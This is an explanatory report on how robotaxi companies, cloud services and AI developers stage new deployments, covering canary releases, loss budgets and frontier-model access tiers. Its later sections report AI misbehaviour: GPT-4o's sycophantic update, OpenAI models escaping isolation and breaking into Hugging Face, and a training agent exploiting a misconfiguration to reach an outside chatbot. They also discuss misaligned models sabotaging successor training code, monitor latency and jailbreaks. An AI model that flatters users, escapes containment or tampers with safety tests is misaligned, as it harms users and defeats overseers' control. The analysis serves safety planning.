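On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. One was for a problem with closed freeway lanes and covered more than 4,400 cars. The other was for a problem at junctions where a person directs traffic. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* links this second problem to the cars' difficulty with police instructions. At the end of November, the cars were still off the freeways. The DMV wants evidence that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and hasn't given a date for their return.

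A company that postpones freeways still has to teach its cars how to leave one safely, because it can't always keep a car inside its operational design domain. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports that while Waymo was still testing freeway driving with part of its fleet, a routing error sent a car that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US 101. The car stopped in the right lane, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got past over about two minutes, then a Honda tried to go around it and there was a crash.

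### A safety record from mostly city streets

Waymo said that its freeway incidents in November caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not appear in its crash statistics. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's calculations for more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Compared with similar human drivers, Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries, 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians.

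These are strong results for the service as a whole, but they don't show that every part of its domain is safe. Waymo offered public freeway rides for only about six months of that record, so most of the miles must come from surface streets, and a poor record on freeways could barely change the average.

The kinds of crash matter as well. Waymo publishes a breakdown of crashes in which an airbag opened, comparing its cars with human drivers over the same distance and in the same areas, whoever was at fault. An earlier version of the data gives these figures:

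| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 155 | 8 |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 35 | 21 |
| Single vehicle | 33 | 0 |
| Between vehicles moving sideways | 15 | 1 |

About two-thirds of the crashes that Waymo's cars avoided, across all the listed types, would have happened at junctions. Freeways have no ordinary junctions, so the cars can't repeat that reduction there. The reduction was 41% for crashes into the rear of another vehicle, which can happen on any road.

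Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's cars and software change constantly, so the current system may differ from the one that drove many of the recorded miles. The total recorded mileage is also roughly what Kalra and Paddock calculated a car would need to drive to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers, but their figure assumed an unchanged car and no deaths. The record is much better evidence about injuries on city streets than about deaths on freeways.

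The DMV treated each entry into a work zone as evidence that the cars couldn't recognise a closed lane, without waiting for an injury. Koopman's approach would similarly count a robot's crossing on red against its safety case, even if nothing hit the robot.

### Cruise's case for San Francisco first

Cruise, by contrast, argued for starting in a dense city. In 2017 its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that cars in San Francisco met challenging situations up to 46 times as often as cars in other places where companies tested. DeBord, in *GM is testing its autonomous cars*, quotes his reply to people who thought starting in simpler places would get Cruise's cars into service sooner. Vogt said he might agree if dense areas were 20% more challenging than suburbs, but in some cases the difference was 4,658%. He expected software developed in the suburbs to need "a complete tear-up" before it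 could work in a dense city.

The two large figures, which are the extreme case, probably describe the same comparison, since 46.58 times the suburban rate is 4,658% of it. But for a situation that is 46 times as common in San Francisco, 1,000 miles there provide as much practice as 46,000 miles in the suburbs. A company that designs its software for wide, quiet roads could spend years improving it and then have to replace it.

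Vogt was arguing about testing, at a time when Cruise had people at the wheel. His "hard first" position is more reasonable than it may sound, because a trained driver could prevent many of the failures from hurting anyone. Cruise ran its first public driverless rides in San Francisco, in 2022, at night, when the streets were emptier, rather than starting in the city's most difficult conditions.

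Waymo's experience only partly supports Vogt's prediction. The company introduced a new combination of hardware and software while preparing for San Francisco in 2021. This may have been the replacement Vogt expected, or an upgrade that was due anyway. Either way, starting its driverless service in Chandler didn't stop Waymo from succeeding in San Francisco.

By autumn 2023 Cruise was expanding quickly. In August California had allowed it to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours, and the company had opened in other cities. On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

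The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing safety and the company's failure to disclose the dragging properly. Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars across the country that week. In November it recalled 950 of them, and Vogt resigned. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business that December. A fatal crash in 2018 had similarly damaged Uber's programme.

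This is weak evidence against starting in San Francisco. A car could fail to recognise a person underneath it in any city, and a quiet suburb would probably take longer to expose the fault. The way Cruise dealt with regulators also led to a crisis of trust after the collision. The case does show a limit of Vogt's method. A company learns little about what its car will do after a rare collision from frequent practice with double-parked lorries and cyclists, and success with these common problems may encourage it to expand before it has found the rare ones.

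### Tesla's supervised cars

Tesla deployed its driving software almost everywhere, with a human in the driver's seat. Since 2020 it has let a growing number of owners use the software, which steers, accelerates and brakes on city streets while they watch the road. They use it in many cities, at all hours and on freeways. Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and in January 2026 it started giving some rides there with no employee in the car.

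Waymo gradually expanded where and in what conditions its driverless cars operated. Tesla allowed its cars on a wide range of roads and in a wide range of conditions from the start, including difficult ones, because a human remained responsible for the driving. With so many owners, Tesla can observe situations that a small test fleet might not encounter for years, without paying anyone to sit at the wheel.

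Tesla's reliance on owners to supervise its software has serious weaknesses. An owner who brakes before a junction may have prevented a crash or may just have been nervous, and Tesla has to work out which. Owners may also stop paying attention as the software improves, and their supervision then no longer limits harm as intended. People outside the car share the risk even though they didn't choose to buy the car.

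Supervised and driverless freeway trips are therefore different settings, even on the same road. When Waymo opened its freeway service in November 2025, Tesla was also offering rides in California that apparently used highways, but with safety drivers at the wheel, according to *Waymo is hitting the highway*. Those trips are useful evidence about how the software handles ordinary traffic, but not about what the car would do at an unexpected closure with nobody to take over.

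Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, argues that companies need more than better AI to deploy driverless cars safely at scale. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes this as a reply to hopes that more data and smarter models will let newer rivals catch up faster. Waymo has an obvious interest in making this argument, but its freeway trouble supports part of it. Its cars drove into closed lanes even though the company had 15 years of experience and millions of supervised freeway miles.

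### Too few companies to compare

What happened next is a poor basis for ranking the three orders, because the companies differed in much more than where they started. Waymo started in the suburbs and now gives more than half a million rides a week, while Cruise started in San Francisco and closed.

| | Waymo | Cruise | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public driverless rides | Suburban Phoenix, 2020 | San Francisco at night, 2022 | Austin, 2026 |
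| Main supervisors before that | Trained employees | Trained employees | Car owners |
| Main sensors | Cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) | Cameras, radar and lidar | Cameras |
| Owner | Alphabet | General Motors | Tesla itself |

Waymo also began in 2009, several years before Cruise. Its parent kept funding it through years of losses, and its managers made different decisions from Cruise's about when to expand and what to tell regulators. Because there are only a few companies, and they differ in technology and management, we can't tell which results were caused by the order of deployment. If Cruise had started in Phoenix and Waymo in San Francisco, Cruise might still have failed and Waymo might still have succeeded.

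Comparisons within one company remove some of these differences. Waymo opens several cities a year, so it could randomly choose which ones start supervised freeway driving early and which start late, then record how soon new faults appeared in each group. The experiment would be imperfect because engineers who found a fault in Dallas would have to fix it in the Nashville cars too, so the late cities would benefit from what was learned in the early ones.

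## How do software canary releases choose who gets a change first?

Software companies can give a new version of a program to a random 1% of users, leave everyone else on the old one, and compare the two groups an hour later. They run this kind of experiment routinely, though it would be awkward for Waymo. It is called a canary release, after the birds that miners once took underground because gas affected them sooner than people. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from its guidance for engineers, calls the users or machines that get the change the canary and the rest the control.

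### One change from start to finish

Clare Liguori, an engineer at Amazon's cloud-computing business, described the company's release process in a 2020 article that Amazon Web Services (2021) reprinted. After a colleague reviews a change, software tests it in several imitations of the live service, then releases it to customers in waves. Amazon divides its service into regions, and each region into separate zones.

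| Wave | Where the new code goes | Usual minimum wait afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A region with few requests, one zone at a time | 12 hours |
| 2 | A region with many requests, one zone at a time | 2 to 4 hours |
| 3 | Three regions in parallel | 2 to 4 hours |
| 4 | Up to 12 regions in parallel | 2 to 4 hours |
| 5 | The remaining regions | 2 to 4 hours |

Each wave starts with a single machine, which typically handles at most 10% of the requests in its region or zone. If no alarm goes off for at least an hour, the system starts updating the other machines, up to a third of them at a time. The whole release takes four or five business days. Amazon had 24 regions at the time, and updating them one by one could have taken weeks.

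An alarm goes off if too many requests fail, answers become slow or the machines run short of processing power. The system then automatically restores the previous version, often before the on-call engineer starts to respond. Teams usually avoid starting releases at night, at weekends and on Fridays, when engineers would take longer to respond.

The first machine to get a change, the canary, needs separate monitoring because the average for the whole service can hide its failures. In Google's example, a bad release fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic. The failure rate for the whole service is then 1%, which could be mistaken for a routine problem. Comparing the canary with the control makes the fault obvious. Google also warns against comparing the service before and after a change, since people use it differently on a Monday than on a Sunday.

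Google recommends comparing a dozen measures at most, chosen for how well they indicate problems that users would notice. With too many, false alarms become common and engineers start to ignore the system. In the smallest canary, engineers should look for unmistakable signs such as crashes, and leave subtler measures for a larger one.

Amazon's gates combine a waiting period with evidence of use. For example, a team can require that customers have used a particular function at least 100 times before the release continues. Amazon also combines the two intuitions about where to begin by starting in a quiet region, where a gross fault will affect few customers, and then going straight to a busy one. Customers in the busy region are likely to use all the new code, so Amazon doesn't wait until every quiet region has had it. Suppose a fault affects one request in 10,000. It has about a 10% chance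 of appearing if the quiet region handles 1,000 requests during its stage, but it is almost certain to appear if the busy region handles 100,000.

### What a small sample can reveal

A canary of 10,000 requests has a 63% chance of containing at least one failure if the fault affects one request in 10,000:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A canary that handles 30,000 requests has a 95% chance of hitting a fault that occurs once in 10,000 requests. But engineers also have to distinguish the new failures from those the old version already has. If the old version fails once in 1,000 requests, a canary of 10,000 requests will have about 10 failures without the new fault and 11 with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, while raising a false alarm on only 5% of sound releases, they would need about 640,000 canary requests, even with a very large control group.

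A canary won't reveal a fault that affects only people outside it, however many requests it handles. For example, a fault in how Arabic text is displayed won't appear in a canary limited to customers who read English. Timing also matters. Google notes that performance faults usually appear only under heavy load, so a canary run at a quiet hour will miss them. Microsoft considers 24 hours long enough for most hidden faults to appear, if the period includes the busiest hours.

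The canary can also spoil the comparison because it often shares a database with the control. If it damages the data, both groups get worse together and the difference between them stays small. Google therefore also recommends fixed limits on failures.

Its calculation of the harm a canary does covers only failed requests, and a footnote excludes incidents such as a data leak. Limiting a bad release to 5% of users makes most sense when the other 95% are unaffected and the 5% can try again. A release that publishes the medical records of 5% of users harms fewer people than a full release would, but those people can't make their records private again.

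Engineers can sometimes test a new version without exposing any users to it. They copy live requests to the new version, compare its answers with the old version's, and discard the new answers. Google warns that this is complicated to set up and less reliable when the two versions share stored data. It is also less informative for a chatbot. Once the new model gives a different answer, the copied conversation is no longer realistic, because the user's next message was a reply to the old model. With an AI agent, engineers who discard its actions also can't see what those actions would have caused.

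### Random users or chosen ones

Random selection gives the canary roughly the same mixture of easy and hard users as the whole service. If 2% of users have old phones that the new version might not support, a random canary of 10,000 people will include about 200 of them. The calculations of Bishop and colleagues assume that future operation resembles past operation, and a random canary roughly meets that condition. Even with a random canary, a company that goes from a day at 1% of traffic to a day at 100% is relying on its clean record to predict a hundred times as much operation, so it needs either good reasons to be confident in the change before the canary starts or steps in between.

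A random draw is also as likely to pick a hospital's account as a hobbyist's. Many companies therefore release changes in rings, which are groups of users in a fixed order. In Microsoft's example, the first ring consists of its own staff, who tolerate bugs well. The second consists of customers who use a wide range of features, served from a small data centre. The third consists of public accounts, ideally free ones. The fourth consists of large internal accounts and European customers, and everyone else comes last.

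Microsoft orders these rings by the problems each can reveal as well as by potential harm. It expects staff to find most of the faults that users would notice. The second ring is a small group of customers with varied habits, who give the release a hard test early because they will use parts of the product that the team hasn't tested extensively. Later rings are meant to reveal problems of scale and problems specific to other countries.

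A drawback of starting with staff is that they are unusual users. An employee with a free account won't discover that the payment page rejects foreign cards. Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing service, has two canary regions that receive updates early, and Microsoft invites some outside customers into them so that usage there resembles usage elsewhere. Its engineers also deliberately cause failures in these regions to practise noticing and repairing them. The next phase adds more varied hardware, still at a relatively small scale.

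A company can combine the two methods by starting with staff and then drawing a random sample within each later ring. Staff run into the faults that anyone would trigger before customers do, and the random samples can reveal faults that depend on who the user is. Engineers should still check small groups separately, because a change that breaks every request from a group making 0.1% of all requests raises the overall failure rate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

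### A budget for losses

Most companies choose the size of each stage by habit or judgement. The algorithm that Li and colleagues developed, partly at the social network LinkedIn, calculates it instead. The company first chooses a loss budget B, the largest total loss it is willing to accept from the experiment, and a tolerance δ, the acceptable probability of exceeding that budget. The release must satisfy

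P(total loss stays within B) ≥ 1 − δ

The total loss is the difference between how the users who received the change fared and how they would have fared without it. Nobody can observe how they would have fared without it, so the algorithm estimates this from the control group.

The company then divides δ among the stages. If each of T stages gets the same tolerance Δ, the chance of staying within the budget throughout is at least (1 − Δ)ᵀ. Setting this equal to 1 − δ gives

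Δ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T)

With δ = 5% and five stages, Δ is about 1.02%. Before each stage, the algorithm uses the results so far to predict the total loss for every possible number of new users. It picks the largest number for which the chance of the loss exceeding B is no more than Δ. If even the smallest group would be too risky, nobody new gets the change. The algorithm never gives the change to more than half the users in a stage, because an even split makes the comparison most precise.

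Suppose an online shop has a loss budget of £1,000 and plans to release a new checkout page in five stages. Before the first stage, its engineers expect the page to make no difference on average, but their uncertainty has a standard deviation of £1 per customer. The chance of losing more than £2.32 per customer is then about 1.02%, so the shop can try the page on about 430 customers. If the first stage's results leave the expected effect at zero but reduce the standard deviation to 20p, the limit rises to roughly 2,160 customers across the first two stages. This simplified example ignores the variation between individual customers, but it shows why a release can grow quickly once the shop has learned more about the page's effect.

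Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on five kinds of simulated release, running each 5,000 times with ten stages and a tolerance of 5%. In four of the five, it exceeded the budget in only about 1.2% of runs. They also applied it to a six-stage release at LinkedIn. Because the real user records were private, they simulated individual users from group averages. With part of the budget held back for later stages, the algorithm produced a schedule roughly like the one LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen by judgement. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the algorithm would have done better.

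In the fifth simulation, the change did more harm at each stage than at the one before, and the algorithm failed to keep the risk within the tolerance because it used mild early results to predict later ones. A company that orders its rings from easy users to hard ones may create this pattern. The algorithm works best when the people in each stage are similar, so a company that uses rings should start each ring with a small group, whatever the previous ring's results.

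The method also assumes that one user's treatment doesn't affect anyone else, which is false of an AI agent that sends emails to strangers. And because it adds up gains and losses, a small convenience for a million users can cancel out a serious injury to one. A developer worried about injuries would have to count them separately, with their own budget.

### Changes that skipped the stages

Three large outages in 2024 and 2025 happened at companies that already released their code in stages. In each case, a change to the data or settings that the code used went out almost everywhere at once.

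CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches for attacks on customers' computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company also sent out frequent files describing new methods of attack, and these skipped the stages. On 19 July 2024 it released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then the file had crashed more than eight million Windows devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

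The fault had been on customers' computers for months before the July crash. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one part of the software was built to use 21 pieces of information, but another part supplied only 20. The tests, and the four files of this type that CrowdStrike released in March and April, accepted any value for the 21st piece, so the program never tried to read it. An instruction in the July file required a particular value, so the program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had released that file partly because the earlier ones had worked, but those files could never have triggered this fault.

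A canary would almost certainly have caught this fault, because the fault crashed machines soon after they received the file. Withdrawing the file protected only computers that hadn't yet loaded it, and staff had to repair many of the others by hand. CrowdStrike now sends each such update to a canary and then to wider and wider rings, with a wait between them. Customers can choose when and where to receive it. CrowdStrike has also corrected the mismatch and added tests that use a specific value in every field.

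Google Cloud's outage on 12 June 2025 followed a similar course. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google had added code on 29 May to the system that checks whether each request is within a customer's limits. Engineers released it region by region, but the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the release. Two weeks later, someone entered a policy with blank fields. Google's database copied it around the world within seconds, and the checking system crashed in every region.

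Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the faulty part everywhere within 40. In one large region, recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because the restarting programs overloaded the database they all needed. Google promised to spread such data gradually, even where the business wants it to be consistent everywhere at once, and to put changes to critical programs behind switches that are off by default, so that engineers can turn on each change one region at a time.

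Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, traced its outage on 18 November 2025 to a change in database permissions that caused a query to return duplicate rows (Cloudflare, 2025). The query produced a file that helps Cloudflare recognise automated visitors, and the duplicates pushed the file past the 200-entry limit of the software that read it. Cloudflare sent the file to its whole network, and the software failed. Errors began before 11:30 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again at 14:30.

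In this case a gradual release made the diagnosis harder. Cloudflare was updating the database piece by piece and generating a new file every five minutes. The file was good or bad depending on which piece ran the query, so the network recovered and then failed again. Engineers at first suspected an attack. A staged change is easy to trace only if the people investigating failures can see which stage each machine is in.

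On 5 December, another change to the settings affected about 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes (InfoQ, 2026). Cloudflare then concluded that it rarely needed to change settings across its network almost instantly, and began releasing them in stages, as it did with code. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May that this work was complete, and the company believes the new measures would have prevented both outages. But on 20 February, a change that engineers made as part of this safety programme, to automate a manual task, caused another outage (Cloudflare, 2026).

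CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had reason to release updates quickly, because attackers soon change their methods and a slow update leaves customers exposed. But an hour's delay to test the update on a small canary would have added little risk for CrowdStrike's customers. Amazon Web Services stages changes to settings the same way it stages code, and it puts urgent security fixes through the usual steps with shorter waits and closer scrutiny. AI developers face the same temptation to skip staging, because they can change a model's standing instructions or the tools it may use in minutes, without retraining it. Either change could expose a fault that every earlier test of the model missed.

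### The update that users liked

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, went through a trial with users. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

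In a post-mortem on 2 May, OpenAI said that its automated tests had generally looked good before the release, and that users who tried the new version in small comparisons with the old one seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none specifically reported flattery. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery. The company gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

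A larger trial wouldn't have corrected the mistake. Ten times as many users would have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much people liked the update, but people like being agreed with. OpenAI had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was partly judging the model by the kind of approval it had trained the model to get. The company believed that this reward had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

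In the earlier model's terms, the detection probability was close to zero despite the trial's many conversations, because nobody was measuring the harm. Someone who enjoys bad advice looks the same in the figures as someone who receives good advice. Reading a few hundred conversations for signs of flattery would probably have revealed more than millions of ratings.

OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics looked good. It promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to the judgement of people who try the model by hand, and introduce an optional phase in which volunteers could comment before launch. Volunteers could notice things that a rating button doesn't record. But people who choose to try an early version are likely to be more experienced, and perhaps more sceptical, than the users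 whom flattery harms most.

### Where a canary works for AI

Canary releases suit changes whose failures appear quickly, cause reversible harm and affect many similar users. AI code completion nearly meets these conditions. Programmers accept or reject each suggestion within seconds, can delete a bad one, and make millions of similar requests. However, a suggestion that opens a security hole may look good until someone attacks the program a year later.

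Harm from medical advice often appears too slowly for a canary release to catch. If a chatbot tells people to ignore an early symptom of cancer, they and its developer may not learn of the mistake for months, so waiting 24 hours before expanding the release would not help. If an AI companion makes lonely people more dependent on it, they may also use it more, which developers would usually count as success. To find such harm, a developer would have to keep some users on the old version for months and ask users of both versions about their lives.

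Rolling back an AI agent doesn't undo the payments it has sent or the files it has deleted. Its developer can restore the previous version within minutes but may never recover the money. A canary release still limits how many people the agent harms, and the developer can limit the harm further by capping payments or by keeping deleted files for a month so they can be restored.

Systems for hospitals or power grids have too few similar users for a canary comparison to show clearly whether an update caused harm. If a developer gives an update to one hospital out of ten and deaths there rise, the cause may be the update or a bad flu season. The developer would learn more by having doctors review individual decisions than by comparing averages.

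Random canaries are even less suited to deliberate misuse. Suppose a new model has 100 million users, and one in a million would try to use it to make a biological weapon. A random canary of 1% has a 37% chance of including none of these people. If it includes one, that person won't report a fault, and withdrawing the model won't take back what they have learned. A developer that fears this kind of harm has better reason to choose its first users by who they are and what it can check about them than to choose them at random.

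## How do AI developers order access to frontier models?

As early as 2019, OpenAI released a language model, GPT-2, in stages by publishing successively larger versions, whereas most developers now give some users access before others. GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it maliciously. In February 2019 it demonstrated the model to a few news outlets and published only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It published a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that many researchers thought the worries overblown and that some suspected a publicity stunt.

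Anyone could download each version of GPT-2. If people had started to misuse the August version, OpenAI could have held back the November one, but it couldn't have recalled the copies already downloaded.

Most frontier models, the most capable models of their day, now run on computers their developers control, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can therefore decide who may send requests, what the model may do in response (answer a question, run code, spend money) and which requests its safeguards block. It can change any of these without changing the model.

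### Why the defenders went first

By April 2026, Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious ones. One was in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

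Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos to 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It didn't release the model to the public. The independent developer Simon Willison agreed with the restriction in a post published on the day of the launch, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

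| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview opened | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Project Glasswing grew | About 150 more, once they met security requirements |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: selected partners |
| 12 June | Anthropic disabled both after a US government order | Nobody, until Anthropic restored access |
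| 6 October | A verification programme opened three levels of access | Security professionals who qualify |
| November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched | Fable 5.2: the public. Mythos 5.2: vetted security teams and life scientists |

The organisations that joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing in June included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It gave them early access despite these stakes because it was mainly worried about attackers using the model, and these organisations were likely targets. They then had time to repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards.

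The rule of lowest harm per detection leaves this benefit out, because it assumes that an early stage reduces later harm only by revealing a fault. Suppose a stage with defenders does 2 units of harm and has a 5% chance of revealing a hole in the model's safeguards, while a public stage does 12 units and has a 60% chance. Harm per detection is 40 for the defenders and 20 for the public, so the rule puts the public first. The expected total harm is then 12 + 0.4 × 2 = 12.8, compared with 2 + 0.95 × 12 = 13.4 for starting with the defenders. But if the defenders' repairs would cut the harm of the public stage by a quarter, starting with them lowers the total to 2 + 0.95 × 9 = 10.55. In this example, a cut of about 5% is enough to change the order.

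The benefit depends on how fast defenders can repair the flaws they find. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and patching them. Until the flaws are patched, anyone who steals a list of them could use it to plan attacks. If each organisation has a 0.1% chance per month of leaking its list or its access, the chance of at least one leak in a month is about 5% with 50 organisations and 18% with 200.

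### One model, two sets of safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public for the first time (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards. When a Fable 5 user asked about a sensitive cybersecurity topic, the system passed the question to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The summary in *Behold Mythos!* lists safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous content, only for Fable 5.

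Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to offer Mythos-level cyber capabilities to everyone. The most likely explanation is that Fable 5's safeguards were strong but imprecise, and kept the dangerous abilities from attackers by blocking them for nearly everyone, including people with good reasons to use them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad. It also said that testers had attacked them for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of what the safeguards block. Anthropic thought someone would probably find one eventually.

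Anthropic had planned in April to try new safeguards on an Opus model first, because that model posed less risk. A failure there would do less harm, but the test may also have been easy. A criminal has little reason to spend weeks breaking the safeguards of a model that can't help much with the crime, so if those safeguards go unbroken, that is weak evidence that they will work on a more dangerous model.

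Three days after Fable 5's public release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. It believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, which the company described as narrow and no more useful to attackers than other public models. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to all developers would halt almost all new model releases.

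A developer can withdraw a hosted model from everyone within hours. But defenders lost access to Mythos 5 along with the public, even though their access was meant to reduce the danger. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company later restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the government's approval.

Since then, Anthropic has adjusted the safeguards and the user groups separately. It loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Security teams now apply for the level of access that suits their work, while life scientists apply through a separate programme. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 again share an underlying model, so a water company's security team and a student can use it on the same day with different capabilities switched off.

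### OpenAI's three stages

Anthropic's sequence mostly concerns customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a sequence that starts earlier, while the company is still training the model. OpenAI had tightened its rules after its models escaped their isolated environment in July and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company.

The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model enters a new stage.

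| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on | What it checks before the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An environment cut off from the internet | Isolation and monitoring | Whether the isolation holds when OpenAI's strongest models try to break it |
| Internal use | The internet, staff messages, source code and company systems | The model's own behaviour, classifiers and monitoring | Whether the model evades restrictions, how it behaves in replays of real coding sessions, and how easily staff can monitor it |
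| External release | Customers and whatever they connect to it | The model's own behaviour, classifiers and later investigation | More safety tests, automated attacks on the safeguards, alerts from internal use and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders |

OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Alignment is the training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. Models at this stage haven't finished their safety training, and researchers may also run them at very large scale. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on a mathematical problem.

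On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a configuration mistake to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though 10,000 agents can together do up to 97 hours of work in that time. This faster shutdown shortens only the last part of the detection lag, because a person or system must still detect the failure and give the order.

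OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposes an earlier gate, requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be full safety cases like those Koopman recommends for cars, but OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration.

### The order depends on the threat

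If the danger is that outsiders will misuse the model, internal use is the small, contained stage. OpenAI knows who its employees are and can see what they ask for. The people it worries about get access at public release, so it makes sense to expand access from staff to vetted customers and then to everyone else. But a clean internal record is weak evidence that the public won't misuse the model, because employees seldom try to get it to help with a crime.

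Internal use may be the most dangerous stage for a misaligned model, which pursues aims its developer didn't intend. An OpenAI employee, unlike an ordinary customer, can connect a chatbot to the company's source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI considers the move to internal use a large change in risk, because the model's actions then directly affect the systems the company uses to develop and run its products. OpenAI watches especially for models sending confidential data outside the company.

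The greatest danger may be to successor models. A misaligned AI that writes training code or safety tests could introduce a fault into the next model, or make one harder to find. Restoring the AI's previous version wouldn't remove anything the misaligned version had already written. Engineers might not know they needed to look for its changes, and if they did, they would have to separate them from legitimate ones.

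OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* partly reflects this. When a model reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability, OpenAI must have safeguards before deploying it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have them during development, even if it doesn't plan to deploy the model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The years-old habit of treating everything before release as preparation no longer makes sense for such a model.

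A developer could rank its deployment settings separately for each threat. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

| Threat | A setting where it does little harm | A setting where it could do most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders misuse the model | Monitored use by staff | Public release |
| The model pursues unintended aims | Isolated research with little computing power | Internal use with permission to change code and training systems |
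| The model gives bad advice that people like | A small group whose results somebody checks | A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users |

When these rankings conflict, the developer has to judge how likely each fault is. With only one possible fault, its probability made no difference to the order, but with two it can. Suppose broad internal use would do 0.1 units of harm if the safeguards against misuse were faulty and 10 if the model were misaligned, while a public chatbot without tools would do 20 units if the safeguards were faulty and 2 if the model were misaligned. Suppose also that both stages are equally likely to reveal either fault. If the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the safeguards are faulty and a 5% chance that the model is misaligned, the expected harm is 0.55 for internal use and 10.1 for the chatbot, so internal use should go first. If better safeguards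 cut the 50% to 1%, the expected harm is about 0.5 for internal use and 0.3 for the chatbot, so the chatbot should go first.

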